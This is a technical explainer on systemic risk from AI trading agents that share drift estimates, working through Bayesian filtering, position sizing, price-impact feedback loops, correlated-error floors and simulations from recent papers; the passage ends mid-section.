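# Correlated trading by AI agents that share an estimate of a hidden market state

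## Hidden returns, estimates and positions

AI trading agents are programs that gather market information, assess an asset and decide how much of it to hold. That decision depends on the asset's average future return, which nobody can observe, so every agent must use an estimate. Many agents may arrive at the same estimate because they study the same prices or because a few companies trained their models. Can trades by thousands of agents relying on the same estimate destabilise a market?

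In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that markets could melt down if AI agents all respond to one signal in the same way (The Next Web, 2026). The size of this risk depends on how wrong the agents' shared estimate is likely to be, how much they trade when it changes, and how much those trades move prices. Most of the theory on these questions predates AI.

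### Drift and volatility

The expected rate of return of an asset is its drift. Volatility measures how widely actual returns scatter around the drift, usually as a standard deviation over one year. A share index with a drift of 8% and a volatility of 20% will return somewhere between −12% and 28% in roughly two years out of three, so a single year's result contains very little information about the drift. The standard model writes the price change over a short interval as

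dS/S = μ dt + σ dW

where S is the price, μ the drift, σ the volatility and dW a random shock that averages zero.

An investor sees the return and has to guess how much of it was drift and how much was shock. Economists call this partial information. In *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information*, Souganidis and Zariphopoulou (2026) model the drift as an unknown number Θ. The investor starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and observes only Y = Θt + B, where t is the time elapsed and B is pure noise (in units that set volatility to one). The best estimate is the average value of Θ given everything observed so far. A filter revises this estimate by Bayes' theorem as each price arrives, using the surprise, which is the part of the new observation that the current estimate did not predict. The drift is one example of a hidden state, and another is whether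 the economy is in a good or a bad regime.

Volatility is much easier to learn than drift, for a reason that Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, sets out in an appendix. To find the average yearly return over a period, take the logarithm of the last price, subtract the logarithm of the first, and divide by the number of years. All the prices in between cancel. Recording them every day, or every second, adds nothing, and only a longer history helps. If volatility is σ and the history covers T years, the standard error of the estimated drift is

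σ/√T

If a share index has a yearly volatility of 20%, an estimate of its average yearly return from 25 years of prices has a standard error of 20%/√25 = 4 percentage points. Suppose the index beat cash by an average of 6 percentage points a year over that period. The usual 95% interval for the true average difference then runs from about −2 to 14 percentage points, which includes the possibility that shares return less than cash on average.

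Volatility behaves differently because each day's squared return gives a new estimate of the variance (the square of volatility). With one year of daily prices, an investor can estimate a volatility of 20% to within about one percentage point. Merton calculates that an estimate of variance from yearly data has about nineteen times the standard error of one from daily data over the same period. These calculations assume constant volatility, but in Merton's own data the stock market's volatility was 27.9% a year from 1926 to 1946 and 13.8% from 1946 to 1978. An investor can still track such changes with a reasonably short delay.

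Drift can't be estimated as precisely in any practical length of time. Halving the error takes four times the history, so a century of data at 20% volatility still leaves an error of 2 percentage points. *Randomized Signature Methods in Optimal Portfolio Selection* (2023) calculates that it takes 6,146 years of data to estimate the drift with a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide. Even showing that an asset has any excess return can take decades. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives a formula for the history required. For an asset whose yearly excess return is a third of its volatility, a respectable figure for a stock market, it gives about 72 years at the usual statistical standards, by which time the drift itself will probably have changed.

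An estimate drawn from price history is therefore likely to be wrong by several points. The effect on the market depends on whether different investors are wrong in different directions. If a thousand investors each made an independent error of 4 points, the error of their average would be about 0.13 points, so the average would be very close to the true drift. But if they all used the same method on the same 25 years of prices, they would get the same estimate, and averaging would not reduce the error at all. The shared error is the part of the error that is the same for everyone and so does not average out.

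Merton suggested supplementing prices with company accounts and surveys of investors' expectations. An agent that can read text has access to more of this material than any investor had in 1980. More evidence can reduce the error in an agent's estimate, but it does not by itself make different agents' errors independent, since they may all read the same accounts.

### From an estimate to a position

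The simplest rule for turning an estimate into a holding is

weight = estimated excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The weight is the share of wealth in the risky asset, the excess return is the return above that of cash, and risk aversion measures how much an investor dislikes uncertainty. The rule balances expected gain against risk. Each extra unit of the asset adds the same expected gain, but the penalty for risk grows with the square of the holding, so beyond some size another unit adds more penalty than gain. Noguer i Alonso includes trading and funding costs in this trade-off; if those are zero, the best holding is the one the rule gives.

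An investor with a risk aversion of 3 estimates an excess return of 6% on shares with a volatility of 20%. The variance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the weight is 0.06/(3 × 0.04) = 0.5, so the investor puts half of their wealth in shares.

If the estimate falls from 6% to 5%, the weight falls to about 42%, so a one-point change in the estimate moves more than 8% of the investor's wealth. A change of 4 points, which is one standard error after 25 years of data, moves a third of it. Ordinary statistical noise can therefore lead the same investor to hold 17% in shares, on an estimate of 2%, or 83%, on an estimate of 10%.

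The weight also depends strongly on variance. If volatility rises from 20% to 30% while the estimate stays at 6%, the weight drops from 50% to 22%. An investor who follows the rule will sell heavily in a turbulent market, even if their estimate of returns hasn't changed.

Real positions move less than this, partly because trading costs money. In Noguer i Alonso's fuller version, an investor stops buying earlier, when the expected return no longer covers both the risk and the cost of the trade. Many investors also cannot borrow or bet on falling prices, and many ignore small changes. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage money for ordinary clients and leave a holding alone until it is half a percentage point away from its target. Such frictions weaken the link between estimate and position, but a large enough revision to the estimate still changes the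 positions of everyone who shares it.

### Price impact and systemic risk

One investor who moves 8% of a million dollars out of shares has no visible effect on the market. If ten thousand such investors act on the same one-point revision, they have more than $800 million to sell and must accept lower prices to find buyers for all of it. Price impact is the change in price caused by buying or selling a given amount.

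Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use about the simplest possible version in a simulated market with language-model traders:

new price = old price + δ × (net purchases / number of agents)

The parameter δ is low in a deep market, where prices barely respond to orders, and high in a thin one. Suppose there are 100 agents. If half of them buy two shares each and half sell two, net purchases are zero and the price does not change. If all 100 sell two shares each, the price falls by 2δ. The volume of trading is just as large in the first case, but the price moves in the second because all the agents are on the same side.

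Evidence from real markets suggests that an order's price impact grows more slowly than its size. Kohli's simulation uses the square-root law, in which selling four times as much moves the price twice as far. In that model, the pressure on the price fades as new buyers arrive, so selling slowly lowers the price less than selling quickly. Impact also scales with volatility, so the same sale moves the price further in a turbulent market.

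When agents' trades move prices, the price history they observe includes the effects of their own trading. If their selling causes a fall, agents who estimate drift from that history may lower their estimate and sell again. But an agent with an independent estimate of the asset's value will see the lower price as a bargain and buy. Noguer i Alonso describes this correction at its most effective: when a public forecast shows that an asset offers an unusually good return for its risk, investors buy it until the higher price eliminates the extra return. Much of the disagreement about AI agents is over which of these reactions is stronger.

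Even a large fall in the market need not be a systemic problem. An agent that picks the wrong shares loses its client's money, but the loss doesn't spread. If bad news about profits takes 10% off an index, shareholders are poorer, but the market has worked as it should. Ross and colleagues reserve the term systemic risk for widespread instability that arises from correlated behaviour and impairs the normal functioning of the system. In a stock market this might mean that sellers cannot find buyers at any sensible price, or that forced sales by one group of investors push others into forced sales of their own. Financial authorities make a similar distinction. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the main task of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee is to find and reduce systemic risks so that the financial system as a whole stays resilient. That task does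 not include protecting investors from losses. So evidence that AI agents trade alike is not enough to establish systemic risk. Their trades must also be large enough, relative to the depth of the market, to stop it working.

### What an AI trading agent is

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the decades-long history of computer trading by how much of the work the machine does. The older algorithms follow fixed instructions, such as splitting a large order into small pieces or reacting to a particular pattern in the order book. Machine-learning systems, which came next, forecast returns or volatility, and people decide how to act on the forecasts. An agent does every step itself, which means it takes in prices, company filings and news, forms a belief, turns the belief into a trade of a definite size, and sends the order to the market. Some agents already do this with real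 money. Most work within limits that people have set, with staff to approve exceptions.

The newer agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that supervision of older algorithms assumes that an inspector can read the logic in the code, that the only state the system carries from day to day is the firm's book of positions, and that the same inputs produce the same trade until someone makes a controlled change. A language-model agent instead gives a written reason for its trade, which may misstate what drove the decision. It may keep a memory of past beliefs that shapes later orders. It can also decide differently on identical inputs, and the company that supplies the model can update it while the trading firm changes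 nothing.

These differences have opposite effects when many agents trade at once. Random variation between runs will tend to average out across thousands of agents, as independent errors in an estimate do. An update from the supplier, however, can affect all the agents that use the model. Each agent may therefore be harder to predict than an old-fashioned algorithm, even while the group as a whole reliably leans in one direction.

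A language-model agent may trade without calculating a drift. It may instead read a week of headlines and conclude that a share looks cheap. This conclusion affects the market as an estimate would, because it determines the direction and size of the agent's order. But it may not change with each new price the way a filter's estimate would, so results about filters do not necessarily apply to language models.

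### Data, models and selling rules

AI agents can be "the same" in several ways. They may have common data, such as the same price history and news feed. They may also have common training, which makes the models themselves alike. The strongest form is two copies of one model, with identical weights (the numbers set during training), but models from rival companies can also resemble each other if they learned from overlapping text or by similar methods. Kohli notes that a single provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. That figure covers chatbots of every kind, so it gives only a rough idea of how concentrated trading agents are.

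Agents may also share a selling rule that automatically cuts their holdings when volatility or losses pass a limit, even when an agent is confident that prices are far too low. Kohli's simulated agents use two such rules. One halves a client's exposure to risky assets once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. The other limits the portfolio's volatility. For a client who normally holds 60% in shares, the limit is 12%, and if volatility reaches 18%, the agent reduces the shares to 40%.

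These similarities often occur together but can also arise separately. A pension fund's spreadsheet and a language model can use the same index history and have nothing else in common. Two copies of one model can read different news about different companies. An optimist and a pessimist with separate data and models will still sell on the same afternoon if both follow the 15% rule and have just crossed its limit. Requiring firms to use different models would not prevent those simultaneous sales, and staggering the limits would not correct a mistaken estimate shared by every copy of a model.

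Researchers disagree largely about which kind of sharing among AI agents matters. Ross and colleagues argue that shared estimates create systemic risk, because an error common to every agent does not shrink as more agents join the market, and the whole population can push prices the wrong way. Another view is that shared estimates mostly steady prices, because agents with a roughly correct estimate of value buy below it and sell above it. The simulated traders of Ross and colleagues did this when their information was accurate. Kohli's results suggest that the danger is common selling rules instead. In that simulation, automatic selling made market-wide sell-offs worse, but concentrating the agents on fewer models did not.

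## How one filter moves many traders together

When share prices fall, shares make up a smaller part of an investor's wealth than planned, which is a reason to buy. But if the investor cannot observe the drift, the fall is also evidence that the drift is lower than they had thought, which is a reason to sell. Investors who filter the same prices in the same way give that evidence the same weight, so they tend to buy or sell together.

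### The Kalman–Bucy filter

Take an investor who starts out believing that a share index has a drift of about 6% a year, give or take 5 percentage points. This starting belief is the prior. Suppose it is a normal distribution with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Write m for the current estimate of the drift and v for the variance of that estimate, so that at the start m = 0.06 and v = 0.05² = 0.0025. If the drift is constant, the best way to revise the estimate is the Kalman–Bucy filter:

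dm = (v/σ²) × (dS/S − m dt)

dv/dt = −v²/σ²

The term in brackets is the surprise, and the ratio v/σ² is the learning rate. The learning rate is high when the investor is unsure of the drift, because any evidence is then useful. It is low in a volatile market, where a bad return is more likely to be noise.

The equation for v contains no prices, so the investor grows more certain at the same slow pace whether the market rises or falls. At a volatility of 20%, 16 years of prices would give a standard deviation of 5 points (20%/√16). Another 16 years would halve the variance and reduce the standard deviation to 3.5 points.

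A drift that changes over time is harder to pin down. Deng, Su and Zhou (2020), in *Relative wealth concerns with partial information and heterogeneous priors*, use a drift that wanders but keeps returning to a long-run average. If the drift's own shocks have a yearly size of σ_μ and it returns to the average at speed κ, the uncertainty follows

dv/dt = σ_μ² − 2κv − v²/σ²

provided that shocks to the drift are unrelated to shocks to the price. The term σ_μ² adds fresh uncertainty as fast as the drift moves, so v settles at a level above zero and stays there. Suppose the drift wanders by 1 point a year and never returns to an average (κ = 0). Then v settles at σ × σ_μ = 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. No length of price history would make this investor any surer.

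The rule that the estimate moves by v/σ² times the surprise does not depend on a normal prior. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou derive the filter for a constant drift and a general prior over a bounded range of positive values, and in their version too a bad surprise always lowers the estimate. They also show that once the investor has replaced the unknown drift with its estimate, the price behaves as if

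dS/S = m dt + σ dW̃

where W̃ is the running total of surprises, scaled by volatility. Past prices give no help in predicting the next surprise.

Investors who start from the same prior and watch the same prices will calculate the same m, v and surprise. They therefore all receive the same shock, which theorists call common noise. *Mean Field Game Systems with Common Noise and Markovian Latent Processes* (Firoozi, Caines and Jaimungal, 2018) extends this structure to a market with one large trader and many small ones, all of whom infer a hidden regime from a single public process. Errors that come from a model's training rather than from prices need not follow any of these equations.

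### One fall, two opposite trades

The investor has $100 and a risk aversion of 3, and cash earns no interest. As in the earlier example, an estimated drift of 6% and a volatility of 20% give a weight of 0.50, so the investor holds $50 in shares and $50 in cash. The index then returns 10 percentage points less than the investor expected. This is an ordinary surprise over three months, when one standard deviation is 20% × √0.25 = 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the fall is quick enough to ignore the expected return over the period and that the investor's volatility estimate stays at 20%.

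The learning rate is 0.0025/0.04 = 0.0625. The estimate falls by 0.0625 × 10 = 0.625 percentage points, to 5.375%, and the target weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05375/(3 × 0.04) = 0.448.

The fall has also reduced the investor's shares to $45. The cash is still $50, so shares make up 47.4% of the remaining $95, which is less than the old target but more than the new one. To get down to 44.8%, the investor sells $2.45 of shares, or 2.6% of their wealth.

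Now suppose the investor had known all along that the drift was 6%. The fall would be pure noise, so the target would stay at 50%. The investor would buy $2.50 of shares, again about 2.6% of wealth, to get back to the target from 47.4%. This trade is in the opposite direction to the earlier one. The price fall, starting position and attitude to risk are the same in both cases, so uncertainty about the drift accounts for the whole gap of $4.95, or 5.2% of wealth.

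The size of this gap depends less on the choice of utility function than the selling does. Many of the theoretical models below use exponential utility, under which investors decide how many dollars of shares to hold without regard to their wealth. In that case, the investor who knows the drift buys $5 of shares to get back to $50, while the investor who estimates it lowers the target to $44.79 and sells only 21 cents' worth. Learning still makes a difference of about $5.

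For small price moves under the original rule, the amount sold after a 1% fall, as a percentage of wealth, is

v/(γσ⁴) − w(1 − w)

where γ is risk aversion and w is the weight in shares. The term on the left is the selling that comes from the lower estimate, and w(1 − w) is the buying needed to restore the old weight. In the example they are 0.52 and 0.25, so the investor sells 0.27% of wealth for each 1% fall. The two are equal when the standard deviation of the estimate is about 3.5 points, the precision that 33 years of prices would give. With more history than that, this investor buys when the market falls, and with less they sell.

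A more careful investor would also prepare for future revisions to the estimate. A fall in price both reduces the investor's wealth and makes the future look worse, so shares are riskier than their volatility alone suggests. In Souganidis and Zariphopoulou's solution for exponential utility, the investor therefore holds less than the simple rule recommends, but still reduces the holding after a bad surprise.

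### Loop gain

So far the fall came from outside and the investor's trade did not affect the price. When many investors sell together, their sales push the price down further, and those who filter prices will see another bad surprise. The loop gain is the further price fall caused by the selling that a one-unit fall sets off. With a loop gain of G, a 1% fall leads to a further fall of G%, then G²%, and so on, and the total is

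1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G)

as long as G is below one. If G is one or more, each round is at least as large as the one before and the fall does not stop by itself. If G is negative, the agents buy as the price falls and the total is smaller than the initial fall.

Suppose AI agents manage wealth equal to 20% of the value of the stock market, and all of them follow the rule above with the same prior. Half of their wealth is in shares, so they own a tenth of the market. Assume few other investors step in to buy, so that selling shares worth 1% of the market lowers the price by 5%. After a 1% fall, each agent sells shares worth 0.27% of its wealth. Together they sell 0.27% × 20% = 0.054% of the market, which lowers the price by a further 0.27%. The loop gain is therefore 0.27, and the initial 1% fall grows to 1/(1 − 0.27) = 1.37%.

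Agents that knew the drift would buy 0.25% of their wealth instead. Their loop gain would be −0.25, and the 1% fall would shrink to 0.8%. Whether agents enlarge the fall or absorb part of it depends on how sure they are of the drift.

| Uncertainty about the drift (standard deviation) | Years of prices that would give it | Loop gain | Final size of a 1% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (drift known) | – | −0.25 | 0.80% |
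| 2.5 points | 64 | −0.12 | 0.89% |
| 3.5 points | 33 | 0.0 | 1.0% |
| 5 points | 16 | 0.27 | 1.4% |
| 7 points | 8 | 0.77 | 4.4% |
| 10 points | 4 | 1.83 | Does not stop by itself |

The loop gain reaches one when the standard deviation is about 7.7 points, which corresponds to less than seven years of prices. Agents that estimate drift from a short recent window are therefore much more dangerous in this calculation than agents with a long memory, even if both groups share an estimate perfectly. In the bottom row, the fall ends only when the agents run out of shares to sell or other investors find prices low enough to buy.

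These figures depend heavily on the assumed price impact. If selling 1% of the market lowered the price by 1%, every loop gain in the table would be a fifth as large, and all would be below one. Under the square-root law in Kohli's simulation, the loop gain would vary with trade size. The calculation also assumes that each agent treats the fall caused by other agents' selling as new evidence about the drift. An agent that anticipates their selling would discount that part of the fall.

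### Good times, bad times and doubt

In the Kalman–Bucy filter, news changes the estimate but not the investor's confidence in it. This is unrealistic for an economy that can switch from growth to recession. A simple alternative is to let the drift take only two values, a high one, g, in the good regime and a low one, b, in the bad regime, with occasional switches that nobody can observe directly. The investor keeps track of p, the probability that the regime is good. The filter for this case, which bears the name of the mathematician W. M. Wonham, revises p by

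p(1 − p) × (g − b)/σ² × surprise

with a further adjustment for the chance that the regime has switched in the meantime. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It is close to zero when p is near zero or one, because an investor who is already sure has little to learn.

The estimated drift is the average of g and b weighted by their probabilities, and the variance of the drift around this estimate is p(1 − p)(g − b)². A surprise therefore moves the estimate by the size of the surprise times the ratio of this variance to the variance of returns, as in the Kalman–Bucy filter. Unlike in that filter, the variance of the drift around the estimate depends on the news.

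Suppose the drift is 12% in the good regime and −8% in the bad one, with volatility at 20%. An investor who is 90% sure of the good regime estimates the drift at 10%. After a quick 10% fall, the investor's probability of the good regime drops from 0.90 to 0.85 by Bayes' theorem, and the estimate drops by 1.1 percentage points. If the investor had thought the regimes equally likely, the probability would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.38 and the estimate by 2.4 points.

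The investor who began 90% sure is now less sure, so the next surprise will shift their estimate more. Under the same assumptions about wealth and price impact as before, the fall raised the loop gain from 0.61 to 0.90. A second fall of 10% would raise it to 1.25, and above 1 each round of selling triggers a larger one. A market of such agents could therefore absorb one shock and then collapse after another of the same size.

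Veronesi (1999), in *Stock Market Overreaction to Bad News in Good Times*, models how this kind of doubt affects share prices. In the model, the drift of dividends switches between two unobservable states at random times, and investors want to hedge against changes in their own uncertainty. In good times, bad news lowers the dividends investors expect and makes them less sure of the current state. Both effects reduce what they will pay, so the price falls by more than the change in expected dividends would justify. In bad times, good news raises expected dividends but also makes investors less sure of the state, so the price rises too little. According to Veronesi, the model explains features of actual share returns, including the clustering of volatile periods, better than conventional models without regime changes.

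David and Veronesi use a two-valued drift to price options, with data on company earnings from 1960 to 1998. In their model, investors' uncertainty makes share prices more volatile, and the volatility changes as beliefs change. This matters because the position rule divides by variance. Agents unsure of the regime would act on a lower estimate and, very likely, face a more volatile market.

Prices can overreact in this way without a wave of selling. If every investor in a market revises the estimate by the same amount at the same moment, nobody wants to buy from the others, and the price drops until they are all willing to keep the shares they have. Heavy trading requires investors to differ, as when AI agents filter prices and pension funds do not. The loop gain calculation relies on such a difference, since it assumes that the investors who own the other nine-tenths of the market will buy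 at some price.

### Inferring the drift from a price that traders also move

Casgrain and Jaimungal (2018), in *Mean Field Games with Partial Information for Algorithmic Trading*, put filtering and price impact into one model. In a mean field game, the traders are so numerous that no single one matters, and each responds only to the average of the rest. The price follows

dS = (A + λν̄) dt + noise

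where A is the hidden drift, ν̄ is the average rate at which the agents buy, and λ is the price impact. An agent can see the price and its own holdings but not what anyone else is doing. It tries to make money over the trading day while paying a penalty for large holdings, and it pays a further penalty for anything it still holds at the close.

In the solution, every agent trades at its group's average rate, plus a correction that pulls its holdings towards the group's average. The gap between each agent's holdings and that average shrinks continuously through the day, so agents that start with very different positions end up with similar ones. The agents never communicate or copy each other. Their positions converge because they have the same evidence, interpret it the same way and have the same goals.

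This model contains no spiral of selling and re-estimation, because each agent can work out the strategy they all follow and calculate what the average agent must be doing. Each agent subtracts the expected effect of that trading from the price change and treats only the remainder as a surprise. At the opposite extreme, the agents in the loop gain calculation subtract nothing. An actual AI agent would correct imperfectly, because it would have to estimate how many others use its method, how much money they manage and how far their orders move the price.

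Casgrain and Jaimungal illustrate the model with 30 simulated agents. The price starts at $5 and tends to return to a hidden level, which is either $4.95 or $5.05. The level is low in the morning and switches to high halfway through the day. The agents identify the low level from prices alone and later detect the switch. The group with more appetite for risk buys while the level seems to be low, because it expects a switch upwards before the close. After the switch, it reverses and bets on a fall. The example shows a shared filter leading agents to buy when prices are low and sell when they are high, but it covers a single simulated day and is not evidence about real markets.

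The Kalman–Bucy filter can produce the same reversal. Deng and colleagues allow shocks to the price and shocks to the drift to be correlated, which makes the learning rate (v + ρσσ_μ)/σ², where ρ is the correlation. If prices tend to fall when future returns improve, ρ is negative. Their main simulations set ρ at −0.8, with a volatility of 15% and drift shocks of 30% a year. The learning rate then settles at about −1.5, so an unexpected fall of 1% *raises* the estimated drift by 1.5 points, and investors who share the filter have a reason to buy. Half of the increase fades in about a month because the drift returns quickly to its average in these simulations. Whether falling prices make these investors more pessimistic or more optimistic therefore depends on the correlation their model assumes before any data arrive.

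The same simulations show that partial information can also make positions steadier. In all three market settings that Deng and colleagues tried with this filter, investors who had to estimate the drift changed their holdings less than investors who could see it. For one of the three investors, the standard deviation of the holding was between a quarter and a third lower. The true drift changes rapidly in these simulations, and the estimate lags behind it and misses the extremes. In the worked example, the drift was constant, so an investor who knew it had no reason to change the target, and having to estimate it added movement.

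### Concern for other investors' wealth

Fund managers often care how their results compare with those of their competitors. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou include this by letting each investor judge success by

own wealth − θ × average wealth of the others

where θ, between zero and one, is the strength of the concern. Suppose that an investor with no such concern would hold an amount α in shares. To get the same exposure in terms of relative wealth, an investor whose peers hold π̄ on average must choose a holding π such that π − θπ̄ = α. If all the investors are identical, π equals π̄, and so

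π = α/(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.5, each investor holds twice as much as they would alone, because each adds shares to keep up with the others, who do the same. A revision of the shared estimate therefore also causes trades twice as large.

This multiplier has its full effect only under exponential utility. In the general solution, it applies to the holding the investor would choose if their wealth were reduced by θ times the average. Under exponential utility, the reduction makes no difference because wealth does not affect the holding. But for an investor who keeps a fixed fraction of wealth in shares, as in the worked example, the reduction multiplies the holding by 1 − θ, which exactly cancels the multiplier. Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017), in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, had already found that the effect of competition depends on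 investors' attitudes to risk. Under exponential utility, competition always led investors to hold more of the risky asset. Under power utility, where an investor without competitors would keep a fixed fraction of wealth in shares, it led them to hold more or less, depending on their risk tolerance.

*Partial Information in a Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Game* (Huang and Sun, 2023) comes closest to describing a crisis. Its investors balance the mean of their final wealth against its variance and also compare themselves with the average. If everyone's wealth falls at the same time, it then tends to fall further. In the paper's numerical examples, this effect is negligible when investors know the expected return and pronounced when they have to estimate it. This supports the view that partial information causes the further losses.

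Even so, the result concerns investors' wealth, not whether the market can still function. None of these games measures systemic risk. They solve for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no investor would want to change alone. In the models of relative wealth, investors can buy or sell any amount without moving the price, so the loop gain is zero by construction. Casgrain and Jaimungal do allow price impact, but their agents can always trade, at a cost that rises steadily with speed, and losses never force any of them to sell. The games explain why positions move together, but explaining how a market stops functioning also requires an estimate of price impact and some account of who might be unable to pay.

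### Investors with different priors

Agents built by different firms may start from different beliefs. How much this helps depends on what they disagree about.

The worked example can also include an optimist and a pessimist, whose estimates are 9% and 3%, with the same standard deviation of 5 points. They begin with 75% and 25% of their wealth in shares. After the 10% fall, each lowers their estimate by 0.625 points. The optimist sells shares worth 3.2% of their wealth, and the pessimist sells shares worth 3.3%. They disagree about how good an investment shares are, but they respond to the news almost identically.

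Differences in confidence have a much larger effect. An investor with an estimate of 6% and a standard deviation of only 2.5 points has a learning rate a quarter as high as the original investor's. They lower their estimate by 0.16 points after the fall but still buy shares worth 1.3% of their wealth. If half of the agents' money followed this investor and half the original one, the loop gain would drop from 0.27 to less than 0.08. Agents with the same average forecast can therefore steady the market if some are much surer than others, while agents with widely different forecasts may all sell together.

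Disagreement about a constant drift also fades as evidence accumulates. For investors who are equally unsure, the gap between their estimates shrinks in proportion to v. The 6-point gap between the optimist and the pessimist would take 16 years to fall to 3 points.

Deng and colleagues study three investors who care about relative wealth and have different priors. The mean of each prior is the true drift, but the standard deviations are 5 points, 10 points and zero. Competition makes all three investors take larger positions, and the increase is slightly greater than when they all have perfect priors. For the least certain investor, competition multiplies the average position by 1.85 instead of 1.81. Deng and colleagues conclude that the investor with the most accurate prior is likely to lead the herd.

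The evidence for this is weak. The investor with the perfect prior also has the greatest tolerance for risk and would hold a large position in any case, so the simulations cannot separate the two explanations. They also use only 64 price paths, and the results are noisy. Without competition, the investor with the perfect prior faces the same problem whatever the other two believe, yet the reported standard deviation of that investor's position is 6.3 in one set of runs and 9.0 in the other. The difference between 1.81 and 1.85 could easily be noise too.

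Disagreement can even make prices react more strongly. In the model in *Belief Dispersion in the Stock Market*, the same bad news makes the market as a whole more pessimistic when investors' beliefs are further apart. After bad news, the pessimists have been proved right and have lost less money than the optimists, so their views carry more weight in the price. This effect comes from shifts in wealth and does not require anyone to revise an estimate. A more varied population of agents would dilute the common surprise, but it would still be exposed to price swings caused by these shifts in wealth.

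## The case that shared estimates create systemic risk

Researchers who expect AI agents to create systemic risk start from the fact that when agents' errors are partly the same, adding more agents improves their average estimate only up to a point.

### Errors that do not average out

Suppose N agents each estimate the drift of a share index. The error of each estimate has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

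(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This follows from adding the N variances of σ² and the N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N². The left-hand term, which comes from mistakes each agent makes alone, shrinks towards zero as N grows. The right-hand term comes from shared error and doesn't depend on N. Ross and colleagues call the right-hand term a floor that "no amount of population scaling can eliminate".

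In the earlier example of 1,000 investors with independent errors of 4 percentage points, the standard error of the average was about 0.13 points. If the investors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.8 points, and increasing the number of investors to a million barely reduces it.

The effective number of agents expresses the same result as a head count. It is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally accurate:

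N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.5, this is 1,000/500.5, or about two. However many agents join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Average correlation | 10 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as | 1,000,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.01, ten agents are worth about nine independent ones, but a million are worth only about a hundred. The formula behind these figures comes from survey statistics, where it accounts for the tendency of people in the same neighbourhood to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to a panel of nine language models from seven model families. If the nine are worth two independent judges, their average correlation is a little over 0.4.

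The effective number measures the accuracy of an average, and it can understate the risk of extremes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that all copy one common choice with some probability and otherwise choose independently. Suppose that probability is 5%, and that buying and selling are equally likely. The correlation between any two agents' choices is then 0.05, so a large population counts as about 20 independent agents. Twenty independent agents would all choose the same side about once in 500,000 rounds, but the copying agents do so at least once in 20 rounds.

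*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), examines the worst outcomes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty model costs each agent that uses it $1 million. If 10,000 agents used separate models with independent faults, the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes would be about $12,000. If they all used the same model, that average would be $200,000, and it would not change with 100,000 agents.

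Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents react to each other. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of its peers' average loss, every loss grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of one half turns the $200,000 into $400,000. But when λ is constant, interaction amplifies a common fault and does not create one. Without a common fault, interaction raises the average loss of a large group but leaves it predictable.

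All these results follow from the definition of correlation and would hold for human traders too. The value of ρ is an assumption until someone measures it. Ross and colleagues put the floor at roughly half of a single model's variance for the language models they tested. A high floor limits how much a market gains from having more AI agents, but it does not show that they make the market worse. They make it worse if they displace investors whose errors were less alike.

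### From shared errors to wrong prices

Ross and colleagues divide each agent's trade into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and it pulls the price towards that value. The non-corrective part is everything else, including responses to recent trends, a news story or a shortage of cash. A non-corrective trade may be sensible for the agent, and it matters for the market only if other agents make the same trade at the same time.

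How far prices stray therefore depends on the strength of correction as well as on the floor. Suppose corrective trades close a fraction k of the gap in each round, and non-corrective trades add a fresh shock. The variance of the gap settles at

variance of the shock/(1 − (1 − k)²)

If correction closes half the gap each round, the long-run variance of the gap is 1.3 times the variance of the shock. If it closes only a tenth, the variance of the gap is 5.3 times that of the shock. Errors that persist from one round to the next, such as false beliefs, leave a larger gap than the formula gives.

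In this framework, a better model can make the market worse, which Ross and colleagues call the capability paradox. Suppose an improved model reduces the variance of each agent's non-corrective trades from 1 to 0.6 but raises the correlation between agents from 0.3 to 0.6. The floor, which is the product of the two, rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The group becomes less steady even though each agent is steadier, and no test of a single agent would detect this. The paradox occurs only if correlation rises by a larger factor than variance falls, which is mathematically possible but not guaranteed.

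Using several models reduces only some of the correlation. If 30% of the variance came from quirks of a model, 20% from circumstances common to every agent, and 50% from each agent's own noise, a population using one model would have a floor of 50%. Ten equally popular models with unrelated quirks would reduce it to 23%, but even an unlimited number could not take it below 20%. In Ross and colleagues' simulations, the main common circumstance was that all the agents started with identical portfolios and so ran out of cash or shares at similar moments, a source of correlation that has little to do with estimates or training.

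### A simulated market with true and false information

Ross and colleagues' market has a single asset and runs for 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. A market maker is always willing to trade, at a fixed spread of 0.5%. Noise traders place random orders that average zero. The AI agents see recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a noisy signal of the true value. They then decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

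In each market, all the AI agents used the same model. The researchers gradually replaced noise traders with AI agents, from 0% to 100%, and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. They ran each set-up five times with different random seeds. For all three models tested, the tracking error fell steadily as the AI share rose. The models that traded most aggressively on a given mispricing kept the price closest to the true value.

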